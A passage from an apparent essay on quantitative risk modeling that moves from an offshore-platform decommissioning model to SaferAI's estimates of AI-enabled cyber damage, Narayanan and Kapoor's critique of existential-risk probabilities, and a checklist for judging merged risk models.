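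The main accounts of the success also come from people with an interest in it. Henrion runs Lumina, which makes Analytica, the software used to build both the platform model and MTAIR's. Lumina's *From controversy to consensus* lists Chevron, Ocean Conservancy and two angling groups among the study's backers. Some of the organizations that supported the plan had also supported the study, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

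The agreement did not lead to any platforms becoming reefs. In *SB 588*, California's Assembly Committee on Natural Resources (2018) found that nobody had applied under the law in eight years. A bill to revise the program drew 9 registered supporters and 40 opponents. By then the federal government had announced plans to open most of its waters to new drilling, and the committee warned that cheaper removal could make new leases more attractive. The model had left out this effect, which had become one of the main objections.

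An unsigned proposal that favors reefs, *Proposal to Amend Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) OCS Decommissioning Regulations* (2026), counts nine federal platforms that no longer produce but are still standing. It says that operators consider the law unworkable because of its liability rules, its requirement that the first applicant pay to set up the program, and how it divides the savings. The state's share of the savings was due to rise from 55% to 80% over time to encourage companies to act early, but none did, so companies would now keep only 20%.

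### Models of narrower harms

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply similar methods to harms that are easier to count. They start with a specific scenario, such as criminals using AI to attack small companies. They estimate the damage without AI, then ask experts how much the estimate should change for an AI system that reaches a given score on a relevant test.

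For cyberattacks, the yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes per year, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The total is $10 million. If AI raises the attempts per group to 14 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $21 million, so AI adds $11 million.

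This figure has a baseline and a unit, and it can be tested early, unlike the probability of an existential catastrophe. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the next year's figures show no increase, people can go back and find the mistake. A regulator could also set a limit on it, as American aviation authorities do when they require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours.

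Getting nine cybersecurity experts to estimate a single scenario took the team at SaferAI, a risk-management organization, eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The team had not yet checked its models against real incident data when it described the results. The method also assumes that the inputs are independent and that defenses stay the same.

One critic suggested that it would be more accurate to show the experts an AI system and ask them directly how much damage it would do. Experts who answer the direct question can allow for things the formula leaves out. For example, if attacks become more profitable, more criminals may join in, and having 150 groups instead of 100 would raise the damage from $21 million to $31.5 million. If companies respond by improving their defenses and the success rate falls back to 2%, the original 100 groups would cause $14 million of damage. The critic added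 that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, and a model built only from their narrow answers would not show that disagreement.

SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and interpret them more consistently. The team also said a direct estimate wouldn't show which stage of an attack contributes most to the damage, and so where defenders should spend their money. Both points seem right, and the breakdown is more useful for choosing a defense, but a direct estimate may be better for deciding whether the total is above a limit. Asking for both takes little extra effort, and a large gap between them would suggest that the formula leaves out something the experts consider important.

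The same choice arises with Carlsmith's premises, where nobody can check either answer against next year's figures. Murray and colleagues meant their method to eventually cover loss of control, but SaferAI has since said it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling without defining it, and there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts and covers mainly cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, finds that even the structure of the scenarios is in dispute. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as nuclear engineers can for a reactor. Until someone settles what counts as good practice,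 a company could choose whichever defensible structure keeps its estimated risk under a limit. In the example above, a limit of $20 million would allow the AI system only if the model includes better defenses.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities at all

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can come from past frequencies, as with car crashes, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid orbits. They think neither is available for AI, so the estimates are personal judgments expressed as numbers.

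A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much with very unlikely events. Suppose someone has made 100 independent forecasts of 1%, and none of the events has happened. The chance of that was 37% if the true probability was 1% each time, and 90% if it was 0.1%. So even 100 forecasts are weak evidence about which figure was closer, although one is ten times the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on someone's intuition isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or small.

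The usual reply is that a government can't avoid the question, because whatever it does makes sense only given some view of the risk. Under the worried model in the decision table, a pause cuts the risk by nine tenths at a loss of 10 units. A pause is therefore better than no new rules if the risk exceeds 10 / (0.9 × 100), or about 11%. A government that accepts those figures and declines to pause is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has stated a number.

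This is correct, but it doesn't improve the available estimates. An observer also can't work out the government's probability from its decision. Officials might put the risk at 30% and still reject a pause because they expect it to remove only a quarter of the risk, which would make the pause worthwhile only if the risk were above 40%.

The reply does suggest a better way to report the result. The analyst can write that a pause is worthwhile if the risk without it is above 11%, and list the assumptions behind that threshold, instead of writing "the risk is 13.6%". She can then report which estimates are above the threshold and which are below. Four of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers (Levinstein, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares) stated totals above 11%, and the other eight stated totals below it. The mean of the nine complete reviews is above the threshold and the median is well below it, so an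 analyst who reported only the mean or only the median would in effect be making the decision herself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies like the pause, which are expensive and depend on a number nobody can check. It is much weaker against the audits in the first decision table, which were the better choice over a wide range of weights.

### A checklist for a merged model

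Someone who receives a merged model, or a figure from one, can ask the following questions.

1. What outcome does the figure describe, by what date, and did everyone estimate that same outcome?
2. What result did each side get from its own model before anyone combined them?
3. Who chose the weights, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
4. Who declined to answer or redrew the steps, and why?
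5. Does each side agree that the merged model represents its argument?
6. Does the answer change if someone splits a step, merges two steps or uses the median instead of the mean?
7. Would a different result change the decision, and at what figure?
8. Which input moves the answer most across the range people would defend, and did anyone on either side supply it?

The analyst can answer the last question by varying each input in turn, as Henrion and colleagues did with their weights. In the eleven-variable network described earlier, changing one of the modeler's own estimates more than doubled the estimated risk. If the most influential input in a merged model is a number the modeler filled in for someone else, the report should attribute the result to the modeler rather than present it as a compromise between the two sides.
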